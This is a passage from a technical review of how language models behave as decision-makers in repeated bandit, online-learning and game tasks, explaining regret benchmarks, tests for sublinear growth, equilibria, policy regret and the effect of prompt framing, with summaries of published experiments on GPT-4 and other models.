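# Regret and Decision Behaviour of Language Models in Interactive Tasks, and the Effect of Task Framing

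## Repeated decision tasks for language models

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers can use one as a decision-maker without changing it. They describe a choice in words, read the chosen option from the model's reply, work out the reward for that option, and ask again. A run may last ten rounds or several hundred. The tasks are mostly old ones from economics and the theory of learning algorithms. Researchers use them because someone who knows the rewards can calculate how much a better player would have earned. The model's regret is the difference between that amount and what the model earned.

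Regret is calculated by subtracting payoffs and doesn't measure emotion, although its name suggests that it does. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the textbook gloss that regret measures how "sorry" a player is, looking back, not to have followed the best option. But a coin that picks between two options has regret in the same sense as a person does, and a model could express remorse after a run with zero regret or write cheerfully after losing heavily. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, include regret in some of their prompts, on its own line, as another fact about the last round. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) computes an expected regret for each decision from beliefs decoded from the model's internal representations.

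### How a round works

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, use a task with five coloured buttons, each of which pays 1 or 0 at its own hidden rate. One round goes like this:

1. The experimenters' program writes a prompt. It gives the rules (five buttons, fixed but unknown rates, a set number of presses, a goal of the highest total) and then the record so far: blue paid 1, green paid 0. It ends by asking for the next button and fixing the format of the answer.
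2. The model replies in text, and the program picks the colour out of the reply.
3. The program draws a 1 or a 0 at the chosen button's hidden rate.
4. The program adds the choice and the payoff to the record, and writes the next prompt.

Other experiments use different response formats. Park and colleagues ask for a probability on each option instead of a single choice. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, require exactly one letter. They discard any other reply and ask again.

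A language model's parameters don't change between rounds, and each prompt is a separate request. Goodyear and colleagues call language models "inherently stateless" for this reason. A human subject who has pressed the green button four times remembers doing so, whatever is on the screen, but a model has only the record in the prompt. If the program leaves out round 3, the model responds in round 4 as if round 3 had not happened. Any learning over the run has to happen "in context", meaning that the model's reply changes because the text in the prompt has changed. Experimenters can therefore switch memory on and off. Gao and Raffo pair a player whose prompt includes past results with a memoryless one, which would be hard to arrange with people.

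Long runs are expensive if each prompt repeats the whole history. Park and colleagues point out that the cost then grows with the square of the number of rounds. One run is never enough, because payoffs depend partly on luck. Twenty runs of 100 rounds take 2,000 requests for one model and one prompt wording.

Two settings affect step 2. A language model produces its reply piece by piece, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The *temperature* controls how the program picks among them. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable piece, so the same prompt should give the same reply. At temperature 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities. This matters in tasks where trying things out is useful, because a model at temperature 1 may try an unfamiliar button by chance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use temperature 0 to isolate what they call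 deliberate exploration. Goodyear and colleagues use temperature 1 so that behaviour varies from run to run.

The other setting is *chain-of-thought reasoning*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. Older experiments ask for this in the prompt, for example by telling the model to think step by step, while some newer models have a built-in thinking mode. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tests two models with such a mode, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and a third, OLMo-3.1-32B, that reasons because the prompt tells it to. Like everything else, the reasoning carries over to the next round only if the program copies it into the next prompt. Otherwise, a plan the model made in round 3 ("try yellow twice more, then decide") is gone by round 4.

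### Three kinds of task

In the first kind of task, the model learns the payoff of every option after each round, which is called *full-information feedback*. Park and colleagues explain it to the model with a small example in which the model puts probability 0.2 on one option and 0.8 on another. The program then reveals that their payoffs were 1 and 2, and credits the model with 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Because all the payoffs are revealed, the model's choice doesn't affect what it learns. The task is hard because the payoffs can change arbitrarily from round to round, even in a way that an adversary has designed to hurt the player, so the model has to decide how far to rely on past payoffs.

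In the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, the player doesn't get that extra information. The options are called "arms", and after each round the player learns only the reward from the arm it chose, which is called *bandit feedback*. In the harder of the two versions that Krishnamurthy and colleagues use, one of five buttons gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the other four does so with probability 0.4. These probabilities are fixed but unknown to the player. Suppose the player has pressed blue and green once each, and got 1 from blue and 0 from green. Blue looks better, but two presses are very weak evidence about a difference of 0.2, and the player has no evidence about the other three buttons. Pressing one of those is *exploration*, which means choosing an option to learn about it even when another looks better so far. A player that explores too little may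 settle permanently on a bad button, but it has to stop exploring at some point to benefit from what it has learned.

In the third kind of task the payoffs depend on another player. A *repeated two-player matrix game* gives each player a short list of actions and a table of points for every combination, and the two play the same table over and over, choosing simultaneously each time. This is the prisoner's dilemma as Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, set it up, with the row player's points first:

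| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A *best response* is an action that scores highest for a player, given what the others do. If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 10 points and cooperating scores 8. If the other player defects, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 0. So defecting is the best response either way. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which every player is making a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. The only one in this game is for both players to defect, which gives them 5 points each, although they would get 8 each if both cooperated.

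Repeating a prisoner's dilemma gives players no reason to cooperate if they know which round is last. Both defect in that round because their choices can't affect later play. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't change what happens in the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If the players don't know when the game will end, a player can gain by cooperating for as long as the other does.

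Other tables have several equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata and colleagues give 10 points to the one who gets their preferred outing, 7 to the other, and nothing to either if they go separately. Going to football together and going to ballet together are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability 10/17. Both then average about 4.1 points, less than in either of the others, because they often go separately. Advising the players to "play the equilibrium" is not much help in such a game, because they still have to settle on one.

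Games differ in how much feedback they give players. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, players are given the full payoff table in words and the other player's past moves, so they can work out what the action they didn't take would have earned. Park and colleagues hide the table but tell each player after every round what each of its actions would have earned. For that player, the game is a full-information task whose payoffs depend on an opponent's moves. In Goodyear and colleagues' study, 18 simulated drivers pick routes through a small road network, and some of the prompts give a driver only its own choice and payoff, which is bandit feedback.

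### Algorithms for comparison

A regret figure means little on its own, because a player who starts out ignorant of the task cannot avoid some loss. Researchers therefore run simple algorithms on the same task and compare their regret with the language model's.

For bandits there are three main ones. Suppose blue has paid 6 times in 10 presses and green once in 2.

*Greedy* chooses the option with the best average so far, which is blue (0.6 against 0.5). It never explores after trying each option once. If the best button gives a reward of 0 on its first try and another button gives 1, greedy never chooses the best button again.

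*UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each button's average reward. The bonus shrinks as the button is pressed more, which favours buttons that have been tried less. In the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues run, the bonus is √(1/n) after n presses of a button. Blue scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and green scores 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21, so UCB chooses green.

*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each button's true rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and presses the button with the highest draw. If it starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it presses green about 38% of the time with this record. The distributions narrow as evidence accumulates, so exploration declines without a preset schedule.

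UCB and Thompson sampling suit options whose payoff rates stay fixed. For payoffs that may change arbitrarily, under full information, the natural starting point is *follow-the-leader*, which chooses the option with the best total so far. An adversary can make this strategy perform badly. Suppose option 1 loses 5 in the first round and option 2 loses nothing. In each later round, one option loses 10 and the other loses nothing, and the losing option alternates, starting with option 2. Follow-the-leader picks option 2 in the second round and loses 10. Option 1 now has the lower total loss, so follow-the-leader switches to it in the third round, when it is option 1's turn to lose 10. The pattern repeats, so follow-the-leader loses 10 in every round after the first, while choosing either option throughout would have lost about half as much.

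Two modifications make the algorithm's choices change less abruptly. *Follow-the-regularised-leader* chooses probabilities that minimise past losses plus a penalty, which stops it from switching all the way from one option to the other at once. With a common penalty based on entropy, each option's probability falls exponentially with its total loss, and the method is also called Hedge or multiplicative weights. *Follow-the-perturbed-leader* gets a similar effect by adding a random amount to each option's total before picking the best. If this noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the method behaves exactly like the entropy version. With suitable settings, both methods are mathematically guaranteed to have average regret per round that tends to zero or below, whatever the sequence of payoffs.

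### Framing

All of these algorithms take in numbers. A language model takes in a description, and the same numbers can come with very different descriptions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues wrote their bandit in two ways:

| | Buttons | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role | someone in a room with five buttons | a recommendation engine for a web page |
| Options | blue, green, red, yellow, purple | advertisements A to E |
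| One round | a press | a visitor |
| Payoff | a reward of 1 or 0 | a click or no click |
| Goal | the largest total reward | the most clicks |

*Framing* is the wording of a task, as distinct from its options, payoffs and available information. If the button and advertisement versions have the same five hidden rates, they differ only in framing. UCB would behave the same way in both because it would receive the same input ("option 1, payoff 1"). So if a model plays the two versions differently, over enough runs to average out luck, the wording caused the difference.

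Papers do not all use the word "framing" in the same way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use "scenario" for whether the task involves buttons or advertisements, and "framing" for whether the prompt includes a hint that the player should balance exploring against using what it knows. Both of these, and the names of the options, count as framing in the wider sense because they do not change the payoffs. Akata and colleagues call the two actions in their games J and F, and Gao and Raffo call cooperation "Blue" and defection "Yellow", so that the model is less likely to recognise a famous game and recite what it has read about it.

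Austin and colleagues state the general point formally. A conventional algorithm works on a symbolic record of the task's structure alone, while a language model works on a text version that adds associations. Their farming version of a bandit task has fields with names like "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". These names are arbitrary labels in the mathematics of the task, and Austin and colleagues class any influence they have on the choice as a departure from reward-driven play. That seems a little strict for the first few rounds, because grassland probably does yield more outside a laboratory, and a player with no other evidence could reasonably start there. Staying there is harder to defend once the desert has produced better harvests.

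Changing a prompt's wording sometimes also changes the information it gives the model. The buttons prompt states that each button's mean is fixed, while the advertisement prompt refers more loosely to "a certain click rate". The difference is larger in Austin and colleagues' clothing version of their bandit, in which the model recommends garments to users, because that prompt also describes the users' preferences and the climate. They acknowledge that their scenarios differ in difficulty as well as theme, and use them to check whether their results generalise. If a model plays the clothing version differently from a plain bandit, the comparison alone can't show whether the difference comes from the story or the extra facts.

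## How regret is measured

Calculating regret requires a benchmark to compare with the player's result. Researchers use several benchmarks, which can give quite different regret values for the same run.

### Three benchmarks for one run

Most of the theory counts losses instead of payoffs. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so the player wants a small total. Write ℓₜ(a) for the loss of action a in round t, aₜ for the action the player chose in that round, and Σₜ for a sum over all T rounds. The usual benchmark is the best single action in hindsight, meaning the one that would have lost least if the player had used it in every round:

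Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

The full name is *external regret*, which helps when other kinds are in play. *Dynamic regret* has a stricter benchmark, the best action of each separate round:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σₜ minₐ ℓₜ(a)

*Swap regret* is the most the player could have gained from a replacement rule such as "wherever I played 1, play 2 instead". If f(a) is the replacement for action a, then

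Swap regret = max over all rules f of Σₜ [ℓₜ(aₜ) − ℓₜ(f(aₜ))]

External regret is the special case of swap regret in which the rule must replace every action with the same one, as Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*. So swap regret is never smaller than external regret. It is also never negative, because a rule may leave every action unchanged.

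Four rounds are enough to show how the three measures differ. The losses below alternate in the pattern that makes follow-the-leader perform badly, and the player starts with action 2 and then chooses as follow-the-leader would.

| Round | Loss of action 1 | Loss of action 2 | Player's choice | Player's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
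| 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 20 | | 30 |

The best single action is action 1, with a total loss of 15, so external regret is 30 − 15 = 15. In every round one of the actions lost nothing, so dynamic regret is 30 − 0 = 30. Swap regret is calculated separately for each action the player used, then added up. The player lost 20 using action 2 in rounds 1, 2 and 4. Action 1 would have lost 5 in those rounds, saving 15. The player used action 1 only in round 3, where action 2 would have saved 10. Swap regret is therefore 15 + 10 = 25.

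A player who foresees the alternation and chooses 2, 1, 2, 1 loses nothing, so dynamic and swap regret are both zero, but external regret is 0 − 15 = −15. Negative external regret means that the player did better than every fixed action, which is possible whenever the losses have a pattern to exploit.

If a player gives probabilities instead of a single choice, the formulas use its average loss in each round. A player who puts probability 0.5 on each action throughout the example loses 2.5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 17.5 and has an external regret of only 2.5. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that no deterministic player can keep its regret low against every sequence. In each round, an adversary who can predict the player's choice gives that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. The player earns nothing, but it must have left some action unused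 in at least half the rounds, and that action would have earned an average of at least half a point per round. The proof applies to a language model that names one action at temperature 0, provided its replies are repeatable.

Dynamic regret can be an unfair standard. If a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions loses 10, every player loses 5 per round on average. The benchmark is the better action in each round, which loses nothing, so every player's dynamic regret grows by an average of 5 per round. Park and colleagues therefore use dynamic regret where the losses change only to a limited extent. In one of their environments, each loss changes by at most 1/√t from one round to the next. In another, the losses flip at three random points in 25 rounds.

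### Random payoffs and a scale from 0 to 1

In a bandit whose buttons have fixed payoff rates, luck affects the actual payoffs, so researchers usually calculate regret from the rates themselves. If μ(a) is the mean payoff of action a and μ* is the highest mean, then

Expected regret = the average, over many runs, of Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)]

In the harder five-button task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, one button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four do so with probability 0.4. Each press of a worse button adds 0.2 to the regret, whether the reward was 1 or 0. A player who presses worse buttons 40 times in 100 rounds has a regret of 8.

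Regret calculated from actual rewards is much noisier than regret calculated from the buttons' mean rates. A hundred presses of the best button earn 60 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, and 25 wrong presses lower the expected total by the same 5 points. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that total reward over 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds could not separate good players from bad ones, and relied mainly on direct signs of failed exploration. Using the mean rates removes the luck in the rewards, but luck can still affect a player's choices, since a player may abandon the best button because its first few presses failed.

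Park and colleagues instead generate a sequence of losses, which may be random, and calculate regret on the losses that actually occurred. This regret can be negative, unlike expected regret in a bandit with fixed rates, where no action has a higher mean than the best one. The "regret" reported in two papers that use random payoffs may therefore not be the same quantity.

The size of the payoffs matters too. A regret of 100 is enormous if rewards run from 0 to 1 and small if they run to 75. Austin and colleagues divide by the regret of a player who chooses the worst option in every round:

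Normalised regret = Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)] ÷ (T × [μ* − μ(worst)])

A score of 0 means the player always chose the best option, and a score of 1 means it always chose the worst. With mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, the worst possible regret is 50 per round. The same choices get the same score if the means are −25, −50 and −75, so runs with gains and runs with losses are comparable.

Over ten rounds without noise, trying each option once and then staying with the best gives a regret of 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, a score of 0.15. UCB1, a standard version of UCB, has the same score in Austin and colleagues' noise-free conditions. A player with a lower score must have skipped an option, either by luck or because something other than the payoffs indicated which was best. Different strategies can get the same score. Choosing the middle option every time scores 0.5, and choosing at random also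 scores 0.5 on average. The score also depends on the number of rounds, so the same three trial choices would score 0.015 over 100 rounds.

### Testing whether regret grows more slowly than the run

A *no-regret* algorithm's regret grows *sublinearly*, meaning more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round tends to zero or below. The condition applies to the worst case. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, write it as a limit on the largest regret any sequence of losses can produce.

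Some algorithms have a proven limit on their expected regret. Hartline shows that Hedge, with a suitable setting, has an expected regret of at most 2h√(T ln k) over T rounds, with k actions and payoffs from 0 to h. With two actions and payoffs up to 10, the limit is about 83 after 25 rounds and 167 after 100. The limit only doubles when the run is four times as long, so the limit on average regret per round halves, from 3.3 to 1.7.

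Nobody has proved such a theorem for a commercial language model, so experimenters have to look for sublinear growth in runs of finite length. Park and colleagues knew of no established way to do this, so they devised two tests.

The first is a trend test. After each round t, divide the regret so far by t, and count how often this average falls from one round to the next. The null hypothesis is that the average has no decreasing pattern, so that a fall is at most as likely as heads on a fair coin. A run of T rounds has T − 1 steps. If the average falls s times, the p-value, meaning the greatest probability of at least that many falls under the null hypothesis, is the chance of at least s heads in T − 1 tosses:

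p = (1/2)ᵀ⁻¹ × Σ C(T − 1, j), summed over j from s to T − 1

Here C(T − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps out of T − 1. With 25 rounds, the p-value is just under 0.032 for 17 falls, under 0.0035 for 19 and under 0.00014 for 21. Park and colleagues apply the test only when the averages are not negative, because they already count negative regret as a success.

The second test is a regression. If regret grows like tᵝ, plotting the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of t gives a straight line with slope β. The slope is 1 for linear growth and 0.5 for growth like √t. Park and colleagues fit this line and take a slope below 1 as a sign of sublinear growth. Negative regret has no logarithm, so they enter −10 in its place, and a few such entries can change the slope considerably. They also report a p-value for the slope, which by the usual convention tests whether the slope differs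 from 0. It evidently doesn't test whether the slope is below 1, since one of their fits has a slope of 1.01 and a p-value of 0.0.

A run can pass both tests and still have linear regret. Suppose a player's regret after t rounds is exactly 2t + 3. Its average regret is 2 + 3/t, which falls at all 24 steps of a 25-round run, so the trend test gives a p-value below one in ten million. The fitted slope in the regression is about 0.78. Yet the player's average regret always stays above 2. A fixed loss at the start is enough to cause this, and a player who has to learn the task will often have one. Longer runs help because they move this player's fitted slope towards 1.

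Park and colleagues acknowledge that their trend test is a weaker but more tractable substitute for testing whether average regret converges to zero or below. The test has two other limitations. The coin-toss calculation treats the steps as independent, which they aren't quite, since each average includes all the earlier rounds. Each run also uses one sequence of losses, while the definition covers every sequence. A pass is therefore evidence only about the kind of sequence the experimenters generated, over about the length they ran. A fail is also limited evidence, because 25 rounds may be too few.

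### When every player has low regret

In a repeated game, the players' regret is related to how often each combination of their actions occurs over the whole run. Hartline shows that these frequencies form a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player has any external regret, and a *correlated equilibrium* if no player has any swap regret.

Both definitions involve an imaginary mediator who draws a combination of actions at random with those frequencies and privately recommends to each player their action in it. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by departing from the recommendation after hearing it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is an easier condition to meet, no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and always play one fixed action.

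In the Battle of the Sexes with prizes of 10 and 7, a couple who alternate between football and ballet average 8.5 each. A player who always went to their own favourite would average 5 against the same partner, and one who changed a particular outing would get nothing for that outing. So neither player has swap regret, and the alternation is a correlated equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium of the single game, where players must choose independently. Hartline stresses that only the overall frequencies have to settle down, and that the players may cycle through their actions forever.

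In real runs a little regret remains, and the result then holds approximately. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) gives the bound that if every player's average swap regret is at most ε, no player could gain more than ε per round by departing from the recommendations. It also notes that low regret doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. For example, always going to football also produces no regret, but it is worse for the partner who prefers ballet.

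The gap between the two equilibria matters when one player is out to exploit another. Hartline has an example in which a leader chooses Up or Down, and a learner with these payoffs plays follow-the-leader:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the leader plays Up for 100 rounds and then Down for 100. The learner plays Left and collects 10 points in the first half. Left then loses 1 point per round, so its total falls to zero after ten more rounds. The learner switches to Right for the last 90 rounds, because Middle would have lost so much in the first half that its total is still negative. The learner finishes with 0 points. Playing Middle or Right throughout would also have earned 0, and playing Left throughout would have lost 90, so external regret is zero. But Middle would have earned 1 point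 in each of the 90 rounds in which the learner played Right, so swap regret is 90. The leader earns 2 points in each of those rounds, although no fixed strategy would have earned it more than 0 per round against a learner who responds well. The leader can't make a lasting gain of this sort against an algorithm with no swap regret. Collina and colleagues also state the converse for two-player games, that a no-regret algorithm that resists such manipulation must be a no-swap-regret algorithm.

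### Opponents who react

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better reply to either move, so mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Two players who both keep external regret low must therefore defect nearly all the time. This is an odd result for a measure of good play, since both players would do better by cooperating. It occurs because the benchmark holds the opponent's moves fixed.

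A common version of the prisoner's dilemma pays 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. An opponent playing *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. A player who cooperates with it for ten rounds earns 30. External regret holds the opponent's ten cooperations fixed, and defecting against all of them would pay 50, so the regret is 20. But no player could have earned 50, because tit-for-tat follows each defection with a defection of its own. Constant defection would earn 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

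The standard reply is *policy regret*. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define it as the difference between the player's result and the result that the benchmark sequence would have produced if the player had really used it, with the opponent reacting accordingly. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in round t, which may now depend on all the player's moves so far. The two measures differ in what the opponent has seen:

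External regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

In the external version, the opponent reacts to the moves the player actually made while the benchmark secretly plays something else. Against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank the simplest players in opposite orders:

| Ten rounds against tit-for-tat | Earned | External regret | Policy regret |
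|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Always defect | 14 | 0 | 16 |

Policy regret still depends on which alternatives the benchmark includes. These figures are based only on constant actions. If the benchmark also included cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, that alternative would earn 32, and the steady cooperator would have a policy regret of 2.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe another way to score well on external regret. Suppose that some action always provokes the opponent into making every action lose the maximum in the next round. A player who repeats that action loses heavily, but its external regret stops growing because every alternative in the comparison loses just as much.

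Keeping policy regret low is harder, and sometimes impossible. For example, an opponent might look at the player's first move and, if it was the wrong one, impose a loss of 1 in every later round. A player who doesn't know which move is wrong may make it. External regret is zero, because all actions lose equally from then on, but policy regret grows with every round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari use this case to prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against opponents with unlimited memory.

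If the opponent remembers only the last few rounds, the player can limit its policy regret by repeating each choice for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and learning from the block's average result. Most of that average then reflects how the opponent responds to the choice after the player has kept repeating it. This slows learning, so an algorithm whose external regret grows like √T gets a policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). The method works against tit-for-tat, which remembers only one round.

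Minimising policy regret can conflict with minimising external regret, so policy regret is not just a stricter form of external regret. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) construct a game in which the payoff for each move depends on the player's previous two moves. If those two were the same, repeating the move yields 1/2 and changing it yields 1. If they were different, every move yields 0. The best plan is never to change, which yields 1/2 per round, but a one-off change in any round would have yielded 1, so external regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. A player can keep external regret low in this game only by accepting a payoff close to zero.

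Such payoffs are contrived, and the same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that changing a few recent moves would hardly affect what they do next. Hedge is stable, but tit-for-tat isn't, because changing one move reverses its next reply. A language model that reads the full record of moves before each choice could be stable or unstable. External regret is therefore easy to interpret when a model faces a fixed sequence of losses or a slowly adjusting algorithm, but against a reactive opponent, a player may have high regret even when it is doing well.

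Later work uses more flexible benchmarks. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) compares a player with a set of expert strategies, each followed from the first round, so that the alternative can also react to the partner. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a *repeated policy regret* in which the benchmark strategy may also change over time. In its prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are those above divided by five, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round and two defectors earn 0.2. The tit-for-tat pair has linear external regret but sublinear repeated policy regret. The unforgiving opponent is still a problem for this measure, because the regret is linear in the worst case if strategies may respond in arbitrarily different ways to different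 histories. Liu and colleagues therefore require players to behave similarly after similar histories.

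## Play when every option's outcome is revealed

Under full-information feedback, a player does not need to explore. Park and colleagues tested such tasks mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B for comparison. All five models date from 2023 and 2024.

The prompt lists the rewards of every option in every past round and asks the model to assign a probability to each option. It gives the number of rounds, sets the goal of a high total reward, and states that the player's choices don't affect the rewards. It doesn't mention regret or explain how to use the history.

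### Random and trending losses

Most runs had two options, 25 rounds and losses between 0 and 10. Park and colleagues generated the losses in four ways:

- **Uniform:** each option has its own fixed range, such as 2 to 7, and its loss in each round is a random number from that range.
- **Gaussian:** each option has a fixed mean, and its losses scatter around that mean in a bell curve.
- **Linear trend:** each option's loss moves in a straight line from a random starting value to a random final one.
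- **Sine trend:** each option's loss rises and falls periodically at its own speed.

The models' regret passed the tests for sublinear growth in most cases. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than follow-the-regularised-leader and follow-the-perturbed-leader, even though Park and colleagues had tuned both algorithms. GPT-3.5 and the open models did worse. Removing the worked example from the prompt, leaving out the number of rounds or adding step-by-step hints made little difference.

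These sequences are fairly easy. The uniform and Gaussian losses have fixed means, so even follow-the-leader does well on them. When losses follow a linear trend, a player who extrapolates the line can beat every fixed action. Doing well on these sequences shows that GPT-4 can average and spot trends, which is less than the definition of no-regret requires.

GPT-4 also had low dynamic regret when losses drifted slowly. It averaged 12.6 over 25 rounds, against 36.6 and 35.2 for versions of the two algorithms that restart periodically. When the losses flipped suddenly at three points, GPT-4 averaged 30.0 against 36.5 and 36.2, a small lead compared with the variation between runs.

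Park and colleagues switched to the cheaper GPT-4o for longer runs. In 500-round runs, they also replaced the full list of past losses with each option's total loss. The table gives the fitted growth exponents.

| Losses over 500 rounds | GPT-4o | Follow-the-regularised-leader | Follow-the-perturbed-leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
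| Sine trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every exponent is below 1, but GPT-4o's is the highest in each row. A run ten times as long has about 7 times the regret with an exponent of 0.85, 4 times with 0.60 and 3.3 times with 0.52. On the sine losses, GPT-4o's p-value in the trend test was also above the usual 0.05 threshold, at 0.09. Park and colleagues link its weaker results at this length to the summarised history.

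Excessive caution may be another cause. In one explanation printed by Park and colleagues, a model writes that option 0 has yielded about 3.52 more than option 1 in every round so far. It still gives option 0 a probability of only 0.8, to avoid being predictable to an opponent. Keeping 0.2 on the worse option lowers the expected payoff by about 0.70 per round, and a player who did this for the whole run would have linear regret.

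### Games with a hidden payoff table

Park and colleagues then let several models play repeated games against each other, with the payoff table hidden. After each round, the program reported each player's expected payoff for every action it could have taken, given the probabilities the other players had chosen.

In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates earns 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects. A player who defects earns 4 and 2 in the same two cases. If the other player cooperates with probability 0.7, the reported payoffs for that round are 2.4 for cooperating and 3.4 for defecting. The player can tell from these numbers that defecting always earns exactly 1 more, but not that both players would gain by cooperating. Its regret is therefore the sum of the probabilities it has put on cooperating, and sublinear regret means that its average probability of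 cooperating falls toward zero.

The other five standard two-player games differ in how far the players' interests agree:

- In the *win-win* game, the same outcome is best for both.
- The *biased* game resembles the Battle of the Sexes.
- The *cyclic* game has no stable pair of fixed actions.
- The *unfair* game favours one player.
- In the *second-best* game, players tend to settle for less than their best outcome.

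Park and colleagues ran each of the six games 20 times, along with 50 random three-player games and 50 random four-player games with payoffs between 0 and 10. The models' regret grew sublinearly in every type of game and was often lower than that of the two algorithms. GPT-4's regret was occasionally negative, and GPT-4 Turbo did at least as well as GPT-4. When all players have low regret, their joint play approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the models often came close to such an equilibrium.

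Games may be easier than arbitrary losses because the other players aren't trying to maximise anyone's regret. Park and colleagues made this point and removed the advantage in their next experiments.

### Two sequences on which GPT-4 failed

The first test used the alternating losses that make follow-the-leader choose wrongly every time. GPT-4 recognised the alternation, predicted the next loss and kept its regret low. It also handled a 500-round sequence that alternates for the first 100 or 200 rounds and then gives one action a loss of 10 in every round, as long as the prompt contained the full history.

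Park and colleagues then disguised the alternation. In odd rounds, action 1 loses a random amount between 9 and 10, while action 2 loses 25/t in round t, capped at 10. In even rounds the two actions swap roles. The alternation is hidden at first because the capped loss is 10 in the first two rounds. It then falls to 8.3 in the third, 5 in the fifth and 1 in the twenty-fifth.

From the third round on, the better action alternates as regularly as before. Over 25 rounds, a player who knew the pattern would lose about 78 in total, while the best single action loses about 156. A player who put 0.5 on each action in every round would lose about 158, a regret of about 2. The only clearly bad plan is to favour the action with the lower total loss so far, because from the fourth round on that action nearly always loses 9 or more in the next round.

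In the second sequence, the losses depend on the player's probabilities. After GPT-4 gives its probabilities, the program makes the more likely action lose 10 and the other lose 0. A player who puts probability p on the more likely action loses 10p. The two actions' losses always add up to 10, so always choosing the better action loses at most 5 per round on average. Regret is therefore at least 10(p − 0.5) per round on average, or 3 if p is always 0.8, and a player can keep it low only by keeping p close to 0.5.

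In 20 runs of each sequence, neither test could reject linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Small models that Park and colleagues trained directly to reduce regret kept it sublinear on both sequences. The prompt may have contributed to the GPT-4 models' failure against the second adversary. The standard prompt includes a statement that the player's choices don't determine the rewards, which is false against that adversary. If the prompt in these runs included that statement, the models were told to rule out the correct explanation of their losses. This can't explain their failure on the disguised alternation, where the statement is true.

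Park and Ozdaglar later cite these experiments as showing that language models "incur linear regret in non-stochastic environments". That is harsher than the original results, in which regret was sublinear on most of the sequences tried. The original paper explicitly leaves open whether the models are no-regret learners.

### Noisy records as an explanation

Park and colleagues propose that a program trained to predict text could have low regret because, with the right kind of training text, it would learn a rule equivalent to follow-the-perturbed-leader.

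In their example, a log shows that a user clicked film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times, then named B as their favourite in a survey. Users don't always click most on their favourite film, so in some logs with the same counts the favourite will be C. A model that predicts such text perfectly will name each film with the probability that it is the favourite, given the clicks.

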